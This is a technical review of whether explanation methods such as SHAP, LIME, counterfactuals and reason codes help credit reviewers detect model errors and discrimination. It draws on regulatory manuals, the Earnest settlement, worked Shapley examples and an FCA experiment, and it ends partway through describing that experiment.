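# Do explanations help people detect errors and bias in credit and risk models?

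## Credit models, explanation tools and the people who review decisions

A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay. Lenders use these models to approve, reject and price loans, and fraud departments use similar models to identify suspicious accounts. Some of these decisions still go through a reviewer, such as a loan evaluator or fraud analyst, who sees the model's output and can accept or override it. Software can now attach an explanation to each score, usually a short list of the inputs that mattered most. The hope is that seeing why the model rejected someone will help reviewers notice when the reason is a bad one.

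In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the standard argument that people usually have prior knowledge of their field and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to lenders in *Explaining Explainability*, a white paper on credit scoring. They argue that an opaque model limits a bank's ability to recognise and override an erroneous score, while an explanation lets the person in charge judge whether the reasons are plausible. These arguments are about what explanations could do. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers actually catch more errors or more discrimination, and the answer depends a good deal on where the reviewer sits in the process and what she knows.

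### From application to decision

The simplest credit model is the scorecard, a table that awards points for each of an applicant's characteristics. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes how a bank builds one in the *Scoring and Modeling* chapter (2024, with text from 2007) of its manual for examiners of credit card lenders. The modeller samples past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts performed well, 1,000 whose accounts went bad and about 750 whom the bank rejected. Statistical analysis then narrows hundreds of candidate characteristics to a few, such as past credit performance, current debt and time with the present employer, that predict which group a new applicant will join. Each possible answer earns points, which add up to the score. Because the rejected applicants never had a loan to repay, the modeller has to infer how they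 would have behaved. The same lack of data later makes it hard to tell which rejections were mistakes.

The points on a scorecard often come from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give the logarithm of the odds of default. According to *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, the lender converts each term of the regression to points by multiplying it by PDO / ln 2, where PDO is the number of points that doubles the odds. If 20 points double the odds, the multiplier is 20 / 0.693, or about 29. A scorecard like this misses interactions between inputs unless the modeller adds them by hand. For example, a run of late payments might matter more for somebody whose cards are nearly full. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, pick up such interactions automatically, but nobody can follow the calculation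 for one applicant as they can with a scorecard. Explanation software is mainly for models like these.

A lender turns a score into a decision by picking a cut-off and lending to applicants who score at or above it. The cut-off is a business choice, since lowering it increases both approvals and losses. Some banks also set score ranges in which the system approves or declines automatically, and another range in which a person reviews the file.

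An override is a decision that goes against the system's recommendation. In *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, the FDIC separates low-side overrides, where the bank lends to someone who scores below the cut-off, from high-side overrides, where it turns away someone who scores above it. The FDIC also sorts overrides by reason. An informational override is based on something the reviewer knows that the scoring process left out. A policy override follows a special rule for a type of application, and an intuitional override replaces the score with the reviewer's judgement.

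The FDIC expects banks to use overrides with considerable caution if the scoring system predicts losses well, since a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. Banks track the share of applicants on each side of the cut-off whom reviewers moved across it. Those rates measure how often reviewers disagreed with the model, but to learn who was right, a bank has to follow how the loans perform. It can do this only for low-side overrides, which approve applicants who scored below the cut-off, because high-side overrides reject applicants and so produce no loans.

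In practice, a reviewer may correct a model's errors but may also add her own. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, gives the state's account of the company's process. Earnest denies the allegations. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. Until 2018, according to the state, underwriters overrode the model at their own discretion on both approval and price, and had no consistent practice for recording why. The state also says that a five-page appendix listed factors to consider but gave no policy for balancing them, and that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.

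### Faults in the data, the logic and the treatment of groups

A score may be wrong because the input data are wrong. The FDIC describes banks that do not report their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit records. The bureau's model might then use the customer's highest past balance as the limit, which makes her seem closer to her limit than she is and lowers her score. To catch this error, a reviewer needs information about the applicant from outside the model's data, such as a card statement that shows the real limit.

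A model can also have accurate data and flawed logic. The FDIC lists construction errors such as wrong formulas, biased samples and unsuitable predictors, and it warns against using a model on a population it wasn't designed for. In an example from outside lending, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but the explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group.

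The word "Posting" is obviously not evidence of atheism, but mistakes in credit models are harder to recognize because many odd-looking predictors may be sound. In *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the US rule about refusal notices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the age of an applicant's car as an example of a scored factor whose relationship to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The relationship may not be clear to a reviewer either, and she would need to know something about how borrowers in general behave before calling the factor a mistake.

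The remaining fault is discrimination. The law forbids lenders to discriminate on protected characteristics, such as race or sex. A model that used race directly would be easy to fault, and the more common worry is a proxy, a permitted input that is correlated with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the average default rate of the college or university the applicant had attended. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such disparities. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the variable, as the attorney general's office reported in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

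An explanation of one Earnest file could have shown an underwriter that the applicant's college lowered her score, but that would have been a reason for suspicion at most. The racial disparity exists only across many files, and finding it requires comparing applicants by their known or estimated race.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all decisions. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an IBM software toolkit, uses a lending example to match explanations to readers. A loan officer checking a recommendation might look at similar past applicants, a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and a bank executive wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall. Local explanations, which take several forms, matter most to people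 who review single cases.

A feature attribution gives each input a signed number for how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction, such as +10 points for income. The most common type is the Shapley value, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted to machine learning under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs to the model one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. It then averages each input's effect over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

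LIME, a feature attribution method from Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many altered versions of the applicant's file and runs each through the credit model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real file, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. In an example from *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, serious arrears on a rejected applicant's latest payment raised the estimated probability of default by 0.08, a bill above 50,000 raised it by 0.05, and an age between 40 and 50 lowered it by 0.02.

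A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Several such explanations can be true of the same refusal.

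People tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to reapply with $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complicated model, either assumption can be wrong, and she can't tell from the explanation.

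Written reason codes are short phrases, such as "length of residence", that lenders put in refusal letters. US law requires them. The CFPB accepts various ways of choosing them. For example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted, so the letter can cite length of residence without saying that it was too short.

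Reason codes can also be false. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted inputs the model used, and that they selected another reason when the true one was missing. Later the company had software generate the reasons. The software sometimes failed, and an employee with no insight into the model then had to work out why it had declined the application.

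Reasons like these lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives further credit examples, in which an explanation might cite employment stability when the model does not use it, or two runs of SHAP with different random seeds might pick out different inputs as important. Usefulness is a separate property, defined as how much an explanation improves the reviewer's decisions, measured by outcomes and not by opinion. An explanation can be perfectly faithful and of no use to the person reading it, which is easiest to see with a scorecard.

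### One applicant on a scorecard

Take an invented lender whose scorecard has three inputs. The average applicant scores 600, and the cut-off is 580. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP attribution takes a simple form:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

The contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of explanation methods with an application to insurance, derives this result in a few lines of algebra.

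| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (% of limit in use) | −1 | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| Income ($ thousands a year) | +1 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Recorded missed payments | −20 | 2 | 0.5 | −30 |

Her score is 600 − 30 + 10 − 30 = 550, and the lender rejects her.

Suppose that she never missed a payment, and the credit bureau put the missed payments of somebody with a similar name on her file. With the correct value of zero, the contribution becomes −20 × (0 − 0.5) = +10, the score is 590, and the lender approves the loan. The original attribution was still faithful, because the model did take off 30 points for two missed payments. A reviewer can see from the attribution that the missed payments mattered, but a false entry looks the same as a true one, so only someone who knows her true record can see the error.

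The attribution might still help by narrowing the search. A reviewer with time for one phone call would do better to ask about the missed payments than about the income, which already counts in the applicant's favour. If she only studies the screen, however, her prior knowledge will lead her to agree with the model, because two missed payments are a plausible reason to reject someone.

A counterfactual explanation could be worse here. The applicant would have scored exactly 580 and got the loan with card utilisation of 40% instead of 70%, but pointing this out directs the reviewer to the wrong line of the file. Reason codes also depend on the comparison group. Compared with all applicants, missed payments tie with utilisation as the main reason. If people who only just passed had 1.5 missed payments on average, the applicant's two missed-payment entries would lower the score by 10 points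 relative to that group, and missed payments could rank lower among the reasons.

The table does not make faulty logic easier to see. If the modeller had derived the weight of −20 from a biased sample, the arithmetic would look just as orderly. To spot the problem, the reviewer would need an independent idea of how much a missed payment should count.

### Overreliance and selective override

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong. A reviewer could avoid it by overruling every decision, so measuring overreliance alone is not enough. A lender wants selective override, which means overruling the model mainly when it is wrong.

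Suppose a model gets 50 files wrong out of 1,000. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 30 of the errors, but she also overturns 60 correct decisions. The lender ends up with 80 errors, 20 from the model and 60 from the reviewer, compared with 50 if it had left the model's decisions alone.

She overruled 60% of the wrong decisions and only about 6% of the correct ones, but she still added more errors than she removed, because 950 decisions were correct and only 50 were wrong. Her 30 corrections would have reduced the total number of errors only if she had overturned fewer than 30 correct decisions, or about 3% of them. With a more accurate model, that limit would be even lower. An explanation that only made her more willing to disagree with the model would reduce her overreliance but could easily raise the total number of errors.

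This count treats all errors alike, which a lender would not. If the 30 corrections prevented large defaults and the 60 bad overrides each lost a small profit, the reviewer might still be worth employing. "Wrong" is also hard to define. A model that gives an applicant a 10% chance of default has not made an error just because she defaults. Researchers usually have to choose a rule, such as counting every approved loan that later went bad as a mistake, and the results depend on that rule.

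### What different studies can measure

Asking reviewers whether they trust a model, like its explanations or feel confident in their decisions is much easier than counting their mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they make. Martens and colleagues list several purposes for explanations, including winning acceptance for a system and revealing its erroneous reasoning. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every recommendation serves the first purpose but works against the second, since some recommendations are wrong. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing but poor explanation can give people an illusion of understanding and lead them to follow flawed advice. They offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, but the point holds logically, because the reviewer with 80 errors could be entirely satisfied with her explanations and sure of every decision.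 Lower trust would not necessarily be an improvement either, since it could lead her to overturn more correct decisions.

In an online experiment, researchers recruit people, often members of the public, and give them prepared loan files. The researchers decide at random who sees an explanation, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the explanation. Because they choose the files, they know where the model is wrong and can count both kinds of override. However, participants may have no lending experience, their decisions don't affect anyone's loan, and they know only what the file contains. To test whether people catch the false missed payments in the example above, a researcher would have to include contrary evidence, perhaps a bank statement, because no explanation could help participants catch the error without it.

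A field experiment also assigns explanations at random, but to people doing their ordinary jobs. Working loan evaluators have training, habits and time pressure, and they may be able to phone the applicant. This setting is realistic, but researchers must wait months or years to see whether borrowers repay, and they can't observe repayment for rejected applicants. As a compromise, some experiments ask professionals to decide old cases whose outcomes the researchers already know.

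In an interview study, researchers ask people who use or check models what they do with the explanations. Interviews can show things that a count of errors would miss, such as staff opening the explanation only after they have decided, to help them write up the file. Interviews are poor evidence of whether decisions improved, because a loan officer who says explanations help her catch mistakes is judging her own performance and may never have learned about the mistakes she missed.

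## What a feature attribution can and cannot reveal

An attribution can show reviewers only what its calculation captures. For the scorecard above, the calculation took one multiplication per input because the model was linear and its inputs were independent. Most machine-learned credit models are nonlinear and have correlated inputs. Whoever sets up the explanation software has to decide how to treat those correlations, and that decision can determine whether a protected characteristic seems to matter at all.

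### The Shapley formula

For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i for one applicant is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs other than i whose true values the model has already received, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum runs over every possible S, from none of the other inputs to all of them. The term v(S) is the model's average output when it receives this applicant's true values for the inputs in S and substitute values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in that average when the model also receives the true value of input i.

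The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in S come first and input i comes next. With three inputs there are six orders, and only one has input 2 first and input 1 next. So when the software calculates the value for input 1, the set containing just input 2 gets a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

As on the scorecard, the contributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. General-purpose software estimates the contributions from a random sample of subsets, so its results vary somewhat from run to run.

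The formula doesn't specify what the substitute values should be. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they choose them. Some use a fixed value for each absent input, such as zero or the average. Marginal Shapley values take the absent inputs from randomly chosen past applicants, whether or not they resemble the current one. Conditional Shapley values take them from people who match the applicant on the inputs in S. Another version uses only people who got a particular result from the model, such as approval, so that the explanation contrasts a rejected applicant with successful ones.

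### An input that copies another

Suppose a model's output is the value of input 1. The data also contain input 2, which always equals input 1 but which the model ignores. Both inputs average 0 across applicants, and one applicant has a 2 on each. Her output is 2 and the average output is 0, so her attributions have to add up to the difference, 2.

| Inputs revealed | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
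|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Input 2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only in the row where the software reveals input 2 alone. In that row, the marginal method fills in input 1 from random applicants, who average 0 on it. The conditional method fills it in from applicants who also have a 2 on input 2, all of whom have a 2 on input 1.

The two inputs can be added in either order, and each order has a weight of one half. Under the marginal method, input 1 raises the output by 2 whether it comes first or second, and input 2 never changes the output, so the attributions are (2, 0). Under the conditional method, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 2 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 1). The unused input's conditional share is smaller when the correlation is weaker. If the two inputs had a correlation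 of 0.5, the same spread and a linear relationship, the conditional attributions would be (1.5, 0.5), while the marginal ones would stay at (2, 0).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a version of this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the marginal method. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone. Changing input 2 doesn't affect the output, so it should get no credit. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right method and warn against trying to improve on it.

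Marginal values require running the model on people who could not exist. In the example, the software might combine a 2 on input 1 with a −1 on input 2. This does no harm when the model ignores input 2, but a complicated model has had no training data on such people, so its output for them may mean very little. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, argues that marginal values therefore give misleading conclusions when inputs depend heavily on each other. But according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), conditional values are hard to estimate and spread credit to correlated inputs that the model may not use directly.

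*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) sets out a common compromise, which is to use marginal values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data. Under this approach, a reviewer looking for a fault in the model's logic would use marginal values. But even marginal values can depend on an accident of training. Suppose the lender refits its model, and the new version happens to return input 2 as the score instead of input 1. Every real applicant gets the same score as before, but the marginal attributions switch from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The conditional attributions stay at (1, 1).

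Now suppose input 2 is a protected characteristic and input 1 is a perfect proxy for it. The marginal explanation gives the protected characteristic none of the attribution, and the conditional explanation gives it half. Both are calculated correctly for the same model and applicant. The marginal explanation correctly shows that the model doesn't use the protected characteristic, but a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the characteristic makes no difference, when every applicant gets exactly the score that a model using it directly would give. The conditional explanation shows the connection but could lead her to think that the model uses the characteristic itself. If the lender keeps the characteristic out of the data altogether, as many do, neither explanation will list it. Lenders may produce a reassuring explanation in good faith, but Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can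 also be used deliberately to hide a model's use of a protected characteristic.

### Whether an attribution adds evidence about the borrower

The software computes an attribution from the model, the applicant's file and background data on other applicants. It has no other information about the applicant, so the attribution can't provide new evidence about whether she will repay. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why the system denied someone credit and asking why she isn't creditworthy, and an attribution explains only the system's decision.

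Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a theorem. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Let R be the payoff she can expect from a given set of information. Then

R(file, prediction, explanation) = R(file, prediction)

The proof relies on the explanation being a function of the file and the prediction. The ideal decision-maker could compute the explanation herself, so seeing it can't change her beliefs. This holds even if she has private information about the applicant, as long as she can also see everything the model used. Randomness in the explanation software doesn't help her either, since it only adds noise.

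The same reasoning shows that the model's prediction is useless to her if she already has all of its inputs. Lenders use credit models because no real person is like her. The theorem therefore allows explanations to be useful, but only if they help a reviewer make better use of information that she already has or could get.

An attribution may help a reviewer who knows something the model's data leave out, such as that the missed payments in the earlier example belong to somebody else. She can then learn from the attribution that this fact matters to the score. It may also spare her most of the work of checking every entry and tracing its effect on the score, which she could do herself with unlimited time. A reviewer who sees only the score and not the file could also learn facts about the applicant from the attribution, but the lender could just as well show her the file.

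Guo and colleagues describe imperfect decision-makers whom an explanation could help. One takes in only part of the file and might find an attribution easier to absorb. Another forms sound beliefs but chooses badly under time pressure, and could use the attribution to decide whether to follow the model. An attribution doesn't help someone who has no idea how the inputs relate to repayment, because she can't judge either the prediction or the explanation. She would need more direct information, such as the probability that the model is right.

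Two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, neither about lending, fit this account fairly well. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what readers had already picked up from the text and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much people learned about the model.

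### The cost of checking

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that nobody can trace a loan application through hundreds of decision trees, so an ideal decision-maker who can is a poor guide to what a loan officer needs. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as settling whether explanations help, but it leaves open whether an attribution makes the reviewer's own check any easier.

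*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In its standard example, a computer reports that a maze has a way out, and a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the report. If the computer also draws the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this sort of check. In the five where they judged that it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a lending task and a fraud task, the combination did not outperform both. It did in the remaining three, but showing only the AI's recommendation and its confidence had the same result. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were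 public, and most of the successes came from question answering, which is very different from reviewing loans.

Experiments that varied the effort of checking give stronger support for the idea that people check an AI's answers when doing so is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where checking the AI's path took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to read reduced it further, and so did larger payments for correct answers.

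An attribution can't show a reviewer that a credit recommendation is correct, because the applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted. Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers with identical files can get the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. An attribution might expose an absurd reason, but Fok and Weld think this is rare, because models often make mistakes for believable reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so a reviewer who rejects its reasoning may overturn a correct decision.

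Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that an explanation must make the answer verifiable to be useful. Information that doesn't make it verifiable can still help, for instance by warning people that the model is unreliable so that they rely more on their own knowledge. An underwriter who sees that a rejection rests almost entirely on one credit-bureau entry might look at the file more carefully, even though she can't verify anything yet. In lending, the two positions lead to much the same practical question of whether the attribution points the reviewer to something she can check with reasonable effort.

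A feature attribution can help a reviewer decide which inputs to check first, but it can mislead her when inputs act in combination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency separately adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect evenly, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each and rank below delinquency and inquiries. If the high utilisation figure is wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would, but a reviewer who checks only the top two reasons won't look at it.

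### Faithfulness and the deletion test

The attribution in that example is accurate in the sense that it divides the joint effect exactly as the Shapley formula requires. Whether it also describes the model faithfully depends on how one measures faithfulness. A common measure is the deletion test, which removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and records how the prediction changes. If the top-ranked inputs are the ones the model depends on, the first few removals should have a large effect.

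On the earlier scorecard, removing an input can mean replacing it with the average applicant's value. The rejected applicant scored 550. If an explanation ranks utilisation and missed payments first, removing one of them raises the score to 580, and removing both raises it to 610. An explanation that wrongly ranks income first does worse on the test, because removing income lowers the score to 540, a change of 10 points rather than 30.

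The version that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its score. After each removal it calculates how much of the total rise in uncertainty has already happened. It then averages these fractions over all the removals and subtracts the result from 1, so a lower number is better. Shapley values that replaced absent inputs with zero got 0.11 on average across the models and datasets, compared with 0.19 for those that used the mean. Versions that did well at deletion tended to do worse at picking out a few inputs, and none of the eight was best on every measure. (None of them made professional fraud analysts more accurate either.)

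A deletion test, too, has to put something in place of the input it removes. In the copied-input example, if the test replaces input 1 with its average, the output falls from 2 to 0, which confirms that input 1 matters. If the test instead infers input 1 from the known value of input 2, the output stays at 2 and input 1 seems not to matter. A deletion test can therefore favour one kind of Shapley value simply because the test and that Shapley value fill in missing inputs in the same way.

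Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four inputs that gives the case a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations on three measures:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between each attribution and the drop in the score when that input is removed. Lower is better.
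- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the two top-ranked inputs remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two inputs are removed, which makes it a simple deletion test. Higher is better.

| Attributions to inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

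Each explanation does better on one measure. The first matches the individual drops perfectly, but inputs 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. There is no measurement error here, because the model is fully known and the arithmetic is exact.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A list of important inputs could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it, and someone has to choose between these meanings before testing whether the list is accurate. A reviewer looking for false entries mostly needs to know what would happen if a particular entry changed. However, testing one change at a time can miss inputs that matter. If a model applies a penalty when either of two inputs is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the test assigns no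 importance to either. A vendor's statement that its explanations are faithful is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor names the measure it used. Even explanations that score well may not help people make better decisions.

### Disagreement between methods

SHAP and LIME often explain the same model differently. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a default model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and compared the inputs each method ranked as most important overall. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, but their order agreed only loosely (rank correlation 0.43, not statistically significant). *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that, on a smaller German credit dataset, several SHAP methods agreed on the top ten inputs, while LIME's top inputs included six of them. A lender that prints only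 two or three reasons could easily give a reviewer different ones depending on the method.

Pratama and Tseng also report that the attribution for income was positive for about half of applicants and negative for the rest, which they treat as a sign of instability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a Shapley value compares an applicant with the average. Even a simple scorecard gives income a positive contribution for people who earn more than average and a negative one for people who earn less.

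Their more worrying result came from giving an applicant's main attributions to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model and asking it to write a short explanation. In one case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. A single case from a model far weaker than those now available is weak evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes. But it shows that a reviewer can receive a false explanation even when the attribution behind it is sound.

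Small choices about data preparation can also change explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the model, Patel then rounded everyone's age to the middle of an age band and compared the explanations for 120 people before and after, using three, five or ten bands and two ways of drawing them. The model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, the SHAP value for age changed by a large amount while the predicted class stayed the same.

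The ranking of inputs by importance barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A reviewer who uses a SHAP explanation as a rough ranking would hardly notice the difference, but one who relies on the exact numbers could be misled. Patel notes that the frozen model was receiving different ages, so part of the change reflects what the model computed rather than a fault in SHAP.

Patel also reran each method on unchanged data to measure its random variation. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. In four of the six conditions, rounding the ages changed LIME's attribution for age no more than rerunning it did. But LIME was the most stable method in the comparison on German credit data, so the ranking isn't fixed. It's worth rerunning an explanation before treating a difference between two applicants as real.

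### Comparing attributions across groups

A lender that knows or can estimate its applicants' race can compare attributions across groups. In a linear model, an input's average contribution differs between two groups by the input's weight times the difference in its average value. Suppose a scorecard subtracts 3 points for each percentage point in the default rate of the applicant's college, and this rate averages 12% for Black applicants and 8% for White applicants. The input accounts for 12 points of the difference between the groups' average scores. This comparison works even if the model doesn't use race. Marginal values suit this comparison because they assign the whole effect to the input the model uses.

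The lender could find the overall gap in scores without any explanation. The attributions show the input responsible for it, which gives someone a specific thing to investigate. They don't establish whether the college's default rate is a good predictor of repayment or whether another input would predict as well with a smaller gap. Average attributions can also miss a problem, since an input that raises the scores of half a group and lowers those of the other half may have an average attribution of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an audit that uses the whole distribution of attributions instead, and reports that it was more stable with SHAP than with LIME on synthetic data.

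Comparing subgroups of loans can reveal a pattern that disappears in the total. Giudici and Neelakantan (2024), in *Shapley values and fairness*, examined 157,269 decisions on New York mortgage applications in 2017. All applications had met the initial requirements of a federal housing agency or a government-sponsored mortgage company, and lenders declined about 6% of them. Giudici and Neelakantan trained models to predict these refusals from race, gender, income and loan features. They added up each input's Shapley values across applicants to get its share of the total attribution, both for all loans and separately for loans below and above the median size.

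| Share of attribution given to race | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, gave race the smallest share of any input when it covered all loans. Someone who audited only that model would probably have concluded that race hardly mattered. Among larger loans, race had by far the largest share. Giudici and Neelakantan call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups vanishes when the groups are combined, and they recommend routinely auditing within groups.

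The recommendation is sensible, but the 91% is much weaker evidence of discrimination than it appears. The figure is race's share of the attribution, and the shares of all the inputs add up to 100% even when a model predicts refusals poorly. In the full data, the correlation between race and refusal was only 0.04. The models had no information on credit history, so race could have been a proxy for differences that the lenders saw and the researchers did not. Giudici and Neelakantan also fitted a separate random forest to each half of the data, so the 3% and the 91% describe different models. Their statistical test doesn't resolve the matter, because they interpret similar results as a significant difference for the logistic regression but not for the random forest.

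The study also differs from an audit for proxies of race. Race was a direct input to its models, and Giudici and Neelakantan compared groups by loan size, not by race. A lender checking its own credit model would keep that one model fixed, leave race out of its inputs, and compare the attributions of Black and White applicants who asked for similar loans.

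## Online experiments on spotting wrong credit decisions

In February 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published an online experiment on spotting wrong credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge the same five credit card decisions.

Participants imagined that they were the applicant, not a loan officer. For each application, they read a profile that they were told to treat as true, then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. They were warned that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for every correct answer.

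The algorithm was a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions about their data. Belton and colleagues trained it on real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They then wrote five applications, of which the tree got two right and three wrong.

### The planted errors

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives each applicant's figures in a table, which leaves out the sixth input, the applicant's total credit card limit.

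| Applicant | Debt collection accounts, last 2 years | Late payments, last 2 years | Credit repaid | Limit in use | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £40,000 | Accept (right) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 96% | £21,117 | Reject (right) |
| 3 | 0, entered as 1 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £40,000 | Reject (wrong) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £180,000 | Reject (wrong) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 80% | £280,000 | Reject (wrong) |

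The third applicant has the same record as the first, except that the algorithm's data include a debt collection account that never existed. Participants could find this error by comparing the lender's message with the profile.

The fourth applicant does have a recent collection account. The tree rejects anybody with one and uses no other information, including this applicant's very high income and low card use. Belton and colleagues call this overreliance on one feature. The tree uses four inputs for the fifth applicant and rejects because of the late payment, the low repayment and the high card use, but it makes the error of ignoring a relevant feature by leaving out the income of £280,000.

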